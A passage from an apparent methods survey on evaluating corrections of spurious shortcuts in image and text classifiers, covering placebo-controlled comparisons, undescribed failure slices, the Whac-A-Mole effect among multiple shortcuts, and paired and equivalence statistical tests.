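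The test of whether the model uses the flagged concepts was to suppress them while it made its predictions, and to compare the result with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The results are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Change to the model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 45.9 | 95.3 | 43.4 |
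| Flagged concepts suppressed | 86.4 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Random concepts suppressed | 84.8 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 45.4 |

On Waterbirds, suppressing random concepts did not help the worst group, so the 17.9-point gain depends on which concepts were removed. The CelebA comparison is inconclusive because the standard error for random suppression is 17.9 points, about twice the 8.4-point difference. The control matches the number of concepts removed but not how much of the representation they carry. It also draws from at most 20 concepts, about four of which were flagged on Waterbirds, so roughly one in five random picks is a flagged concept.

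The flagged CelebA concepts correlated only weakly with the person's sex and seemed to respond to the shape and length of hair. A direction can therefore be a shortcut without matching the feature named in a written description, so a gain from suppressing it is weak evidence about the model's reliance on that feature.

Vitry and colleagues tested only uncorrected models. Running the same procedure before and after a correction would show whether the sea concept still scores highly. But the score comes only from misclassified images, and a corrected model has fewer of them. The comparison should use concepts that score consistently over many errors, or a test set with enough unusual backgrounds to produce many errors.

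### Why heat maps are weak evidence

A heat map, or saliency map, that moves from the background to the object doesn't prove that a correction worked, because such maps can be wrong about what a model uses. The map for the tennis racket photograph, for example, was wrong about the person.

Many saliency maps use the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, so they can miss a feature the model still uses. Suppose the racket score is the evidence from the racket plus the evidence from the person, capped at 1. If the racket supplies 0.6 and the person supplies 1, the total is above the cap, so a tiny change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet removing the whole person lowers the score from 1 to 0.6.

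Heat maps are also hard to turn into a measurement. Plumb and colleagues point out that someone has to look at the map for each image, guess what it means, and then decide whether the guesses form a pattern. They also cite two studies by Adebayo and colleagues (2020, 2022) as reasons to doubt that some of these methods help people find faults in models.

Some corrections train the model's explanations directly. *Right for the Right Reasons*, one of the methods that Plumb and colleagues compared with their own, penalises the model when its explanation highlights regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Because this training optimises for a cleaner heat map, a cleaner map afterwards can't serve as an independent test of whether the model still uses the feature. Heat maps can still suggest which features to edit or erase.

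### Whether a last-layer correction survives further training

Last-layer retraining leaves the shortcut in the representation, so later training could bring the reliance back. For example, if someone replaces the last layer of the corrected bird classifier and trains the new one to recognise different species, nothing of the correction remains, because every other layer is identical to the ERM model's.

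The other case is continued training on data with the old correlation. In the calculation above, the best weight on the shortcut is zero when refitting on balanced data, but at least 1.47 on data where the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time. This suggests that further training would push the weight back up, though a small learning rate or a short run might leave it low.

Kirichenko and colleagues' main experiments measure the corrected model without training it further. Their closest evidence concerns ImageNet classifiers, which tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

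| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 21.4% |
| ImageNet plus copies with the texture replaced | 34.7% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet | 20.5% |
| Ordinary ImageNet, last layer refitted on the altered copies | 34.0% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary images erased the entire gain from the altered copies, even though that correction had trained every layer. The fine-tuned model was still more accurate than the ordinary one on several test sets, which Kirichenko and colleagues take as a sign that its features had improved while its last layer went back to favouring texture. A correction that changed only the last layer, as in the fourth row, has no improved features to retain. This comparison involves a different shortcut and no written description, so it is a reason to run the test on a language-guided correction, but it can't replace that test.

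Ravuru and Srivastava's version of DFR that fine-tunes the whole network trains all the layers on balanced groups, so it is another form of correction rather than a test of whether the model still uses the feature. With BERT on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 67.03%, nearly five points below that of the version that changes only the last layer.

A direct test would fine-tune the corrected model on new data similar to what it will receive in use, and measure the mean probability shift on held-out counterfactual pairs at several points during training. The ERM model needs the same additional training for comparison. If the new data happens to be balanced, the ERM model will also rely less on water, and a low shift in the corrected model would show little about how well the correction lasted.

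## Testing failures that the description did not mention

Editing or erasing the named feature tests only that feature. An undescribed slice is a set of examples on which the model fails for a reason the description doesn't mention. If the description of the bird classifier's shortcut was "water background", undescribed slices might contain blurred birds, birds half hidden by reeds, or watermarked photographs. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids known shortcuts, and removing those can push the model toward unknown ones.

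### What each explanation predicts

If the correction improved robustness in general, accuracy should also rise on slices the description did not mention. If it only reduced reliance on water, accuracy should stay about the same on most of these slices and may fall on some. Suppose the classifier also relies on a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of landbirds. In a watermarked picture of a duck on a lake, the lake favors "waterbird" and the watermark favors "landbird". Once the classifier ignores the lake, the watermark may be enough to produce "landbird". This error is a problem for anyone who wants to use the classifier, but it is evidence that the correction reduced reliance on water as intended.

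Several exceptions make the test less clear-cut:

- The slice may overlap with the named feature. If most of the blurred landbirds in the test set are over water, a classifier that ignores water will do better on blurred landbirds without being any better at blur.
- The correction may change features that the phrase doesn't name. An editor that replaces the whole background also erases a watermark in the corner, so reliance on watermarks falls too.
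- The slice may have no room to move. A slice at 99% can't rise much, and one where the model is wrong by a wide margin can improve internally without any prediction changing.
- Someone may have chosen the slice for the first model's errors, in which case almost any retraining raises its accuracy.
- Generic methods don't help everywhere, and some make particular slices much worse.

### The Whac-A-Mole study

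In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the training data has two shortcuts and a correction addresses one. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car pasted onto the middle of a background, with another object to its right. The model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The urban backgrounds are alleys and crosswalks, and the country ones are forest and field roads. The urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and the country ones include cows and horses.

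In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 8,000 images, half of each class, so neither matches in only about 20 images.

Li and colleagues computed in-distribution accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. They subtracted this from accuracy on images where only the background is wrong (the background gap), only the object is wrong (the object gap), or both are wrong (the combined gap). They also tested methods that use shortcut labels, but gave them labels for only one shortcut. One of these methods, subsampling, discards images until the labelled groups are the same size. Accuracies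 are in percent, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Labels available | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in training | ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
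| Object | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Every method narrowed the gap for the labelled shortcut and widened it for the other one. With background labels, group DRO's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object is wrong, and rose from 28.4% to 39.5% on images where both the object and the background are wrong. A fourth method, which the table leaves out, showed the same pattern with either set of labels.

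DFR's object gap widened by only 2.4 points, which could be chance, but the changes under group DRO and subsampling are far too large for that. Alavi, who rebuilt the dataset with the official generator, reports 125 test images for each combination of car, background and object, so each single-shortcut gap is based on 250 images. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is a little over two points.

Worst-group accuracy can improve even as a model relies more on one of its shortcuts. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars of 28.4% for ERM and 50.6% for EIIL, which infers groups from an undertrained model. In the matching run by Li and colleagues, however, the object gap grew from −11.2 points with ERM to −24.7 with EIIL.

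EIIL and *Just Train Twice* both depend on how long the undertrained model is trained. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time. After two passes, they matched the background and the object about 71% of the time each. With the one-pass model, EIIL nearly closed the background gap (−4.2) but widened the object gap. With the two-pass model, the background gap grew to −21.5 and the object gap shrank to −6.8. The number of passes therefore determined which shortcut got worse, so the error-based groups used as a control can also target a particular shortcut.

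### An additive rule for several shortcuts

Alavi derives, for a simplified linear model, when removing one shortcut makes a slice worse. Each example has a core feature and several shortcuts. Each feature points to the correct label with some fixed probability $p$, and given the label, the features are independent of each other. The strength, or salience, of a feature is the log-odds that it is right:

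$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With unlimited data, logistic regression adds up these log-odds, because independent evidence multiplies the odds. A feature that is right half the time has $s = \log 1 = 0$ and gets no weight. An ideal correction randomizes the described shortcut in every training example, so the shortcut is right only half the time and its weight drops to zero, while the other weights stay the same.

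Now take a group of examples whose core feature is right but whose shortcuts in some set $F$ point to the wrong label. Let $U$ be the shortcuts that the correction did not randomize. The margin for the group is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in U,\; j \notin F} s_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in U,\; j \in F} s_j$$

and the model gets the group right exactly when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time ($s = 2.20$), an undescribed shortcut 95% of the time (2.94), and the described shortcut 80% of the time (1.39). There are four groups:

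| Shortcuts that point to the wrong label | Margin before correction | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.53 | 5.14 |
| Described only | 3.76 | 5.14 |
| Undescribed only | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 |

Before the correction, the model gets the third group right because the core feature and the described shortcut together outweigh the undescribed one (2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.64). After the correction, the core feature alone is too weak, so the model gets that group wrong. The smallest margin still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75. Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's margin rises with every shortcut that the correction covers, and its accuracy never falls. The model goes from right to wrong on a particular group if the newly covered shortcut was helping that group and the group's old margin was no larger than the shortcut's salience.

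The corrected model in this example would pass a counterfactual test of the described shortcut, since changing that shortcut has no effect. But the undescribed shortcut has more weight than the core feature, so it now decides every prediction. Accuracy on data like the training set falls from 96.7% to 95%, which is how often the undescribed shortcut is right. Worst-group accuracy is zero before and after the correction.

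Which shortcut the description names also matters. If it had named the stronger one, the remaining shortcut (1.39) would have been weaker than the core feature (2.20), and the model would have classified every group in the table correctly. The description doesn't need to name every shortcut, as long as the core feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined.

The equally weighted average margin over the table's last two rows is −0.75 both before and after the correction, because the correction lowers one row by 1.39 and raises the other by the same amount. Mixing images on which the named feature helps with images on which it misleads can therefore hide the effect, so researchers should report an undescribed slice separately for each kind. In UrbanCars, this split separates the 17-point loss under group DRO from the 11-point gain.

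The result also depends on how many images are edited. If the described shortcut were randomized in only a quarter of the training images, it would still predict the correct label 72.5% of the time and keep a weight of 0.97. The margin for the third group would then be 0.22, and the model would still classify that group correctly. If accuracy on a slice doesn't drop, the correction may have been weak.

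### Tests of the rule

Alavi first fitted logistic regression to simulated data with three or five shortcuts of random strength. Across 19,200 combinations of the already covered shortcuts, the newly covered shortcut and the group, 99.4% of the accuracy changes had the predicted sign, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When half of the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The simulated data satisfies the assumptions of the theory, so these results confirm the algebra and show that it works with finite samples, but they are not evidence about neural networks.

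An experiment on telling cats from dogs in small photographs comes closer. Alavi added four shortcuts to the photographs: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch five times for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, and measured accuracy on all 16 groups.

Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set but 0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9% once all four shortcuts were covered. Of the 512 combinations, 72.5% changed significantly, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been helping the model while another, uncovered shortcut misled it.

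Groups in which only covered shortcuts mislead the model were predicted to keep their accuracy when the correction covered another shortcut, but they lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when it covered the last one. The core feature in these images is weak (it supports only about 73% accuracy), and the remaining shortcuts had been leading the model to the right answer on images where the core feature failed. An undescribed slice can therefore lose accuracy because its images are hard, even when no undescribed shortcut misleads the model there.

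In a further test, Alavi added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups in which only the new shortcuts misled the model. It fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and rose in none, so the model did not learn to avoid shortcuts in general.

The losses were much smaller on photographs. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled the model. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction and to 85.8% with the watermark correction. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably gave it a stronger core feature than the network trained from scratch. The smaller loss would be barely detectable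 on a slice of 250 images, because 3.8 points is about two standard errors if the two scores are independent.

*MiMu* (2025) suggests that the effects of shortcuts don't always add up. With background and watermark shortcuts together, accuracy was between the accuracies for each alone. If the effects had added up, accuracy would have been lower with both than with either one. One explanation it offers is that a weak shortcut reduces the model's reliance on a strong one.

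A flip-rate test can also miss shortcuts when a model uses several of them. Suppose the core feature contributes 1.0 to the score and two undescribed shortcuts contribute 0.8 each. Reversing one shortcut lowers the score from 2.6 to 1.0, so the prediction stays the same, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and changes the prediction. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, a flip-rate test on single shortcuts found nothing in three of five runs, while a test of changes in the score found all eight. Checks for undescribed shortcuts should therefore record the score as well as the label.

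### Finding slices automatically

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, search for slices with captions and a large language model. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. A learned map translates the classifier's representation of each image into the space of CLIP or a similar model.
2. The method subtracts the average position of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
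3. It retrieves the captions closest to this difference, 200 of them for ordinary photographs. For waterbirds they include gulls and ducks on the ocean, and for landbirds, birds in bamboo forests.
4. GPT-4o reads the captions, without the images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, along with test sentences for each one.
5. Images of the class that match an attribute's sentences poorly form a candidate slice. The slice counts if its error rate exceeds the class's by at least 10%.

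On chest X-rays, the target was a known shortcut, using a chest tube as a sign of a collapsed lung. Many patients in the data already have a tube as treatment, and classifiers do worse on patients without one.

LADDER then corrects the model separately for each hypothesis. It labels held-out images by whether they seem to have the attribute and retrains a copy of the final layer with DFR. At test time, each image goes to the layer whose attribute it matches best. Someone verifying a correction could use these layers as controls for one another by scoring every layer on every slice. If the descriptions matter, each layer should improve most on its own slice. If all the layers improve about equally on all the slices, the retraining itself probably explains the improvement.

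If each image is sent to a single layer, an image on which two shortcuts mislead the model gets a correction for only one of them. An X-ray of a patient without a chest tube may also be sent to the wrong layer, because it contains no tube to match.

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues measure success by precision at ten, the share of the ten images ranked highest for a slice that belong to it. LADDER scored about 50% higher than earlier methods on medical images. But computing this score requires slices that researchers already know about, so it is weaker evidence that the method can find a shortcut nobody has noticed. GPT-4o's training data may also have described the shortcuts in well-known benchmarks such as Waterbirds.

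To find slices that the description did not mention, researchers can discard the hypotheses that restate it and test the rest. They should run the search on both the original and the corrected model. In one of Alavi's runs on Waterbirds with watermarks, an automatic search for shortcuts found the watermark only in its second round, after a correction for the background. Researchers should also test the slices on fresh images.

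### Slices found by people and natural shifts

People can notice undescribed slices that an automatic search misses, such as cartons without a watermark in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image datasets. Li and colleagues found that a standard ImageNet classifier recognised only 48% of cartons, although its overall accuracy was 76.1%. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation photographs do. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, overall accuracy fell to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

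People looking for slices shouldn't know the description. Someone who has read "water background" will tend to sort the bird photographs by background and may overlook the watermark. A researcher could show two or three people a sample of errors and correct answers, ask them to write down what the errors have in common, and finalize the resulting slices before anyone sees the corrected model's scores. If two people independently describe the same problem, it is less likely that one person imagined it.

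Li and colleagues also tested whether corrections for other ImageNet shortcuts increase reliance on the watermark. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the accuracy gained by adding a watermark to carton images grew from 30 points to 36. That increase amounts to only three of the 50 validation cartons, so the UrbanCars results are much better evidence of one shortcut growing as another shrinks.

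Distribution shifts are another source of test slices that were not designed around the description. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet images. If the description names the background, ObjectNet partly tests the described failure, while ImageNet-C comes closer to testing only failures that the description did not mention. For the bird classifier, photographs from another camera or season would be useful if the mix of backgrounds stays the same.

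### Accuracy expected from average accuracy

A model that improves in general usually improves on hard slices too. To measure whether a slice improved more than that, researchers use effective robustness, which is accuracy on a slice minus the accuracy that ordinary models of the same average quality reach on it. They train uncorrected models that vary in size, amount of data or length of training, plot slice accuracy against average accuracy, and fit a curve $\beta_S$. For a model $f$ and slice $S$,

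$$\rho_S(f) = A_S(f) - \beta_S\big(A(f)\big)$$

where $A_S$ is accuracy on the slice and $A$ is average accuracy.

Reducing a model's reliance on water changes its average accuracy even if it recognises birds exactly as well as before. Kirichenko and colleagues' grey-background test images avoid this problem, so the invented figures below use accuracy on grey backgrounds as the average. This is 92% for ERM and 94% after correction.

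| Slice | ERM | Expected at 94% | Corrected model | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred birds | 60% | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 63% | 80% | +17 |

The five-point gain on blurred birds is about what any slightly better classifier would show, but the gain on waterbirds on land is not. High effective robustness on both slices would mean the correction had produced generic robustness, while values near zero on both would mean the corrected model was just a better bird classifier. The curve is reliable near 94% only if it includes enough uncorrected models around that point, and two or three runs with different seeds won't provide enough.

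### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Making a model more robust in one way can make it less robust in another, so generic robustness training won't necessarily raise accuracy on every slice. Adversarial training, for example, uses images slightly altered to cause errors, and it makes the model more accurate under such attacks. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that it can also increase the model's reliance on shortcuts.

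They start with a linear regression model with weights $\theta$. If an attacker can change the input by a vector of size at most $\epsilon$, measured by the $\ell_p$ norm, the average loss under attack is

$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1-c_1^2$. The new part is the size of the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, which determines how far the attacker can move the prediction.

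Suppose a core feature and a shortcut always have the same value in training. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature then makes the same predictions as a model with 0.5 on each. An $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the total length of the change, can move the core-only model's prediction by $\epsilon$ but the other model's by only $0.71\epsilon$, so training against this attack favors the model that uses the shortcut. An $\ell_\infty$ attack, which limits the change to each feature separately, can move both predictions by $\epsilon$, so the shortcut has no advantage. But if the shortcut's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a model with a weight of one third on the shortcut alone makes the same predictions, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack can move them by only $0.33\epsilon$.

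Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with two networks that had standard training. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy each network lost when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones. A ResNet-50 trained against a strong $\ell_2$ attack had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

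On Waterbirds, with only the last layer refitted, the gap between usual and unusual backgrounds grew for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. This is strong evidence for $\ell_2$ training, but the $\ell_\infty$ result is about what chance would produce.

They also used a simple version of the comparison with expected accuracy. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so they divided accuracy on each shifted dataset by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio stayed roughly constant for ImageNet-C but was lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, where backgrounds change. They concluded that increased reliance on shortcuts caused the extra drop in accuracy.

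However, the ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy can fall without adversarial training. For example, if one standard network scores 75% on ImageNet and 30% on ObjectNet, and a weaker one scores 60% and 18% (invented figures), the ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A curve fitted to many standard networks of different quality would account for this, but the study has only two, which is too few to fit one. The ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results don't depend on the ratio, so they better support the conclusion about backgrounds.

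Common augmentations can also reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.5%. It also reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 26.7 to 14.8 points. On UrbanCars, it reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0.

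Researchers therefore can't assume what the generic effect on an undescribed slice would be, and have to run the matched controls on that slice. If accuracy on blurred birds rises by five points after both the real correction and a placebo correction, the description contributed nothing to that gain. If the placebo leaves accuracy on watermarked waterbirds on lakes unchanged and the real correction lowers it by four points, the loss is specific to the description, as the additive rule would predict.

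## Combining the tests into a verdict

The tests give separate figures for accuracy, reliance and undescribed slices, which can conflict. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their held-out edits on four corrected versions of BERT and measured how much the mean probability shift had shrunk. The table shows the results for three of those versions, along with their accuracy on the worst of six groups of MNLI test pairs. All figures are averages over three seeds.

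| Correction | Reduction in the mean shift | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 62.1% |
| DFR, last layer only | 62.3 ± 6.3% | 37.9% |
| DFR, whole network | 61.9 ± 5.9% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 51.7 ± 22.8% | 71.3% |

The two versions of DFR in the table shrank the shift by about the same amount, but the last-layer version lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy while the other gained 6.5. The last-layer version also lost 3.4 points on ordinary MNLI data, so it probably became worse at the task in general. A model has smaller shifts when all its predictions are less confident, which may explain some of the last-layer version's 62% reduction.

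### The description-specific effect

The description-specific effect is the correction's change minus the placebo correction's change. For any measure $M$, such as worst-group accuracy or the flip rate,

$$E_M = (M_{\text{correction}} - M_{\text{ERM}}) - (M_{\text{placebo}} - M_{\text{ERM}}) = M_{\text{correction}} - M_{\text{placebo}}$$

The ERM score cancels out, so a badly tuned ERM baseline can't inflate the effect, but a badly tuned placebo can. Researchers still need the ERM model to measure how much shortcut reliance there was to remove and how much of the total gain is generic. If there are several placebo runs, $M_{\text{placebo}}$ is their average.

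The description's effect has to be computed separately for accuracy and for reliance on the shortcut, because the description may account for most of the change in one and little of the change in the other.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher corrects the bird classifier with the phrase "water background", then repeats the procedure with the placebo phrase "bird facing left". The last three columns are in percentage points.

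| Measure | ERM | Placebo | Correction | Correction's change | Placebo's change | Description-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 71% | 78% | +18 | +11 | +7 |
| Flip rate when water becomes land | 30% | 27% | 8% | −22 | −3 | −19 |
| Accuracy on undescribed slices | 65% | 70% | 69% | +4 | +5 | −1 |

The description accounts for 19 of the 22 points by which the flip rate fell, so it reduced the model's reliance on water. But it explains at most 7 of the 18 points by which accuracy rose, because the other 11 also appeared under the placebo and are therefore generic. Someone who compared the corrected model only with ERM would miss this and conclude that the large fall in reliance had caused the large rise in accuracy.

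The placebo may have raised accuracy by giving more weight to waterbirds, which would help the model recognize them on any background, including land. Many of the remaining errors could be on small or half-hidden birds, and ignoring the water doesn't help with those.

The corrected model still changes its answer on 8% of pairs. Suppose a placebo edit that turns lakes into oceans flips 5% of each model's predictions. The change from water to land then accounts for about 3 points of the corrected model's flip rate, compared with 25 for ERM and 22 for the placebo model. The corrected model uses water much less than before but may still use it a little.

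### Result patterns and the claims they permit

| Claim | Flip rate on held-out edits | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer uses the shortcut | Falls by more than under the placebo correction, and differs from the rate for placebo edits by less than a margin fixed in advance | Erasing the feature's direction changes no more predictions than a random shift of equal size |
| The model uses the shortcut less | Falls by more than under the placebo correction, but may still exceed the rate for placebo edits | Accuracy rises in the groups where the shortcut misled the model |
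| The correction masks the shortcut at the last layer | Low at first, but rises again when the model trains further on data with the old correlation | The representation still encodes the feature |
| Another shortcut has replaced it | Falls by more than under the placebo correction | On a slice where an undescribed feature misleads the model, accuracy is lower than under the placebo correction |
| The gain is generic only | Changes about as much as under the placebo correction | Accuracy rises about as much under the placebo correction |
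| Undecided | The interval is too wide, or the edits failed their audit | There is no placebo correction, or only one run of each kind |

Several rows can apply to the same model. A correction can reduce the use of water, mask what remains at the last layer and shift some reliance to a watermark, and the claim should then include all three effects. The invented case supports "uses the shortcut less". It doesn't show whether the correction masked the shortcut, because nobody trained the model further, and a probe that detects water in the representation couldn't settle this.

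If reliance falls as much under the placebo as under the correction, the model does use the shortcut less, but the description isn't the reason. If reliance and general accuracy both fall, as in last-layer DFR on BERT, the researcher first has to check that the model still responds to edits of the core feature.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Worst-group accuracy usually comes from few images. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

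$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the invented test set has 100 waterbirds on land. The standard error is 4.1 points for the corrected model's 78% and 4.5 points for the placebo's 71%. If the two models had been tested on different images, the standard error of the seven-point difference would be 6.1 points and its 95% interval would run from about −5 to +19.

Both models saw the same images, though, so a paired comparison is more precise. It discards the images on which they agree:

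| | Placebo right | Placebo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correction right | 68 | 10 |
| Correction wrong | 3 | 19 |

The standard error of the difference is now 3.5 points. Under McNemar's test, the p-value is the probability that 13 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 3, which is about 9%. The seven-point gain is therefore suggestive, but 100 images are too few to confirm it. The 19-point effect on the flip rate is much more secure, because with 200 pairs per model its standard error is at most about 3.7 points even without pairing.

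Paired tests need only each model's answer to each example. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies when language models should hand work to tools, compares conditions using three runs each. It treats the resulting equivalence as suggestive until someone runs a paired test on the 5,000 individual items, which would take no further model calls.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. The hardest MNLI group in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests has 87 examples, so each one changes accuracy by 1.15 percentage points. Three different corrections of RoBERTa all average 77.01% on this group, or 67 right answers out of 87, while ERM averages 62.

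If a researcher tests ten independent undescribed slices at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of slices. In the invented case, with 500 images in all, the one-point loss has an unpaired interval of about −7 to +5, so a replacement shortcut could still be causing a loss of several points.

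### Variation between seeds

A second run of the same procedure gives a different model. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate this variation from the noise due to the choice of test items. If each run had its own fresh test sample, the variance of the difference between methods A and B would be

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \bar v_A}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + \bar v_B}{n_B}$$

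where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, $\bar v$ the average variance due to test items, and $n$ the number of runs. A larger test set shrinks only $\bar v$. More runs shrink both terms, but only because each run has new test items.

Every run usually uses the same test set, so more runs give a better estimate of the difference on those items but can't show whether it would hold on others. Suppose the correction and the placebo each have five runs, and worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The seven-point difference then has a standard error of 1.9 points on this test set. Adding in quadrature the 3.5 points from the paired comparison, as a cautious allowance for the choice of images, raises the standard error to about 4 points, so the difference is less than two standard errors from zero. In this case, more images would help more than more runs.

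The placebo runs should use different phrases as well as different seeds, so that their spread includes the luck of the phrase.

A single run can also give a misleading estimate of reliance. The product of experts reduced BERT's mean shift by 51.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three seeds, so one seed could have shown a reduction of about 30% or about 75%.

### Why a non-significant flip rate does not show zero reliance

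In the invented case, the corrected model flips on 8% of the water-to-land edits and 5% of the placebo edits. With 200 pairs of each kind, treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference is not significant, but this does not show that the model has stopped using water, because the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 7 points or more (2.8 standard errors). A smaller test would have been even less likely to detect an effect, so treating a nonsignificant result as evidence that the shortcut is gone would favor weaker studies.

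An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no effect. The researcher fixes a margin $\delta$ before the experiment, below which a difference is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests then use the statistics

$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

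and the result counts as equivalent if $T_-$ is significantly above zero and $T_+$ significantly below it. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

Suppose the margin is 5 points. The same difference of 3 points leads to different conclusions with different amounts of data:

| Pairs of each kind | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly above zero? | Within 5 points? |
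|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.0 to 7.0 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 pairs, the result is undecided. With 1,000, the model still uses water, but the effect is smaller than the margin. The report should include both findings, because "no longer uses the shortcut" here means "uses it by less than 5 points".

The same calculation applies to the pattern of "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, which Ravuru and Srivastava tested on only 27 pairs. The t-statistic of −1.64 on BERT implies a 90% interval for the mean shift from roughly −15 points to 0. The effect could still be about as large as the one for shared words, the strongest in their table, so "undecided" is a better verdict than "not used".

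#### Choosing the margin

The equivalence margin has to be smaller than an effect that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, which was also the smallest effect that its criteria counted as a preference. The paper acknowledges that a finding of equivalence is therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares kinds of probe, sets its margin at twice a tolerance measured in the same models. For the bird classifier, the spread of the flip rate between ERM runs could serve as the tolerance, provided that an effect as large as the resulting margin would be harmless in use.

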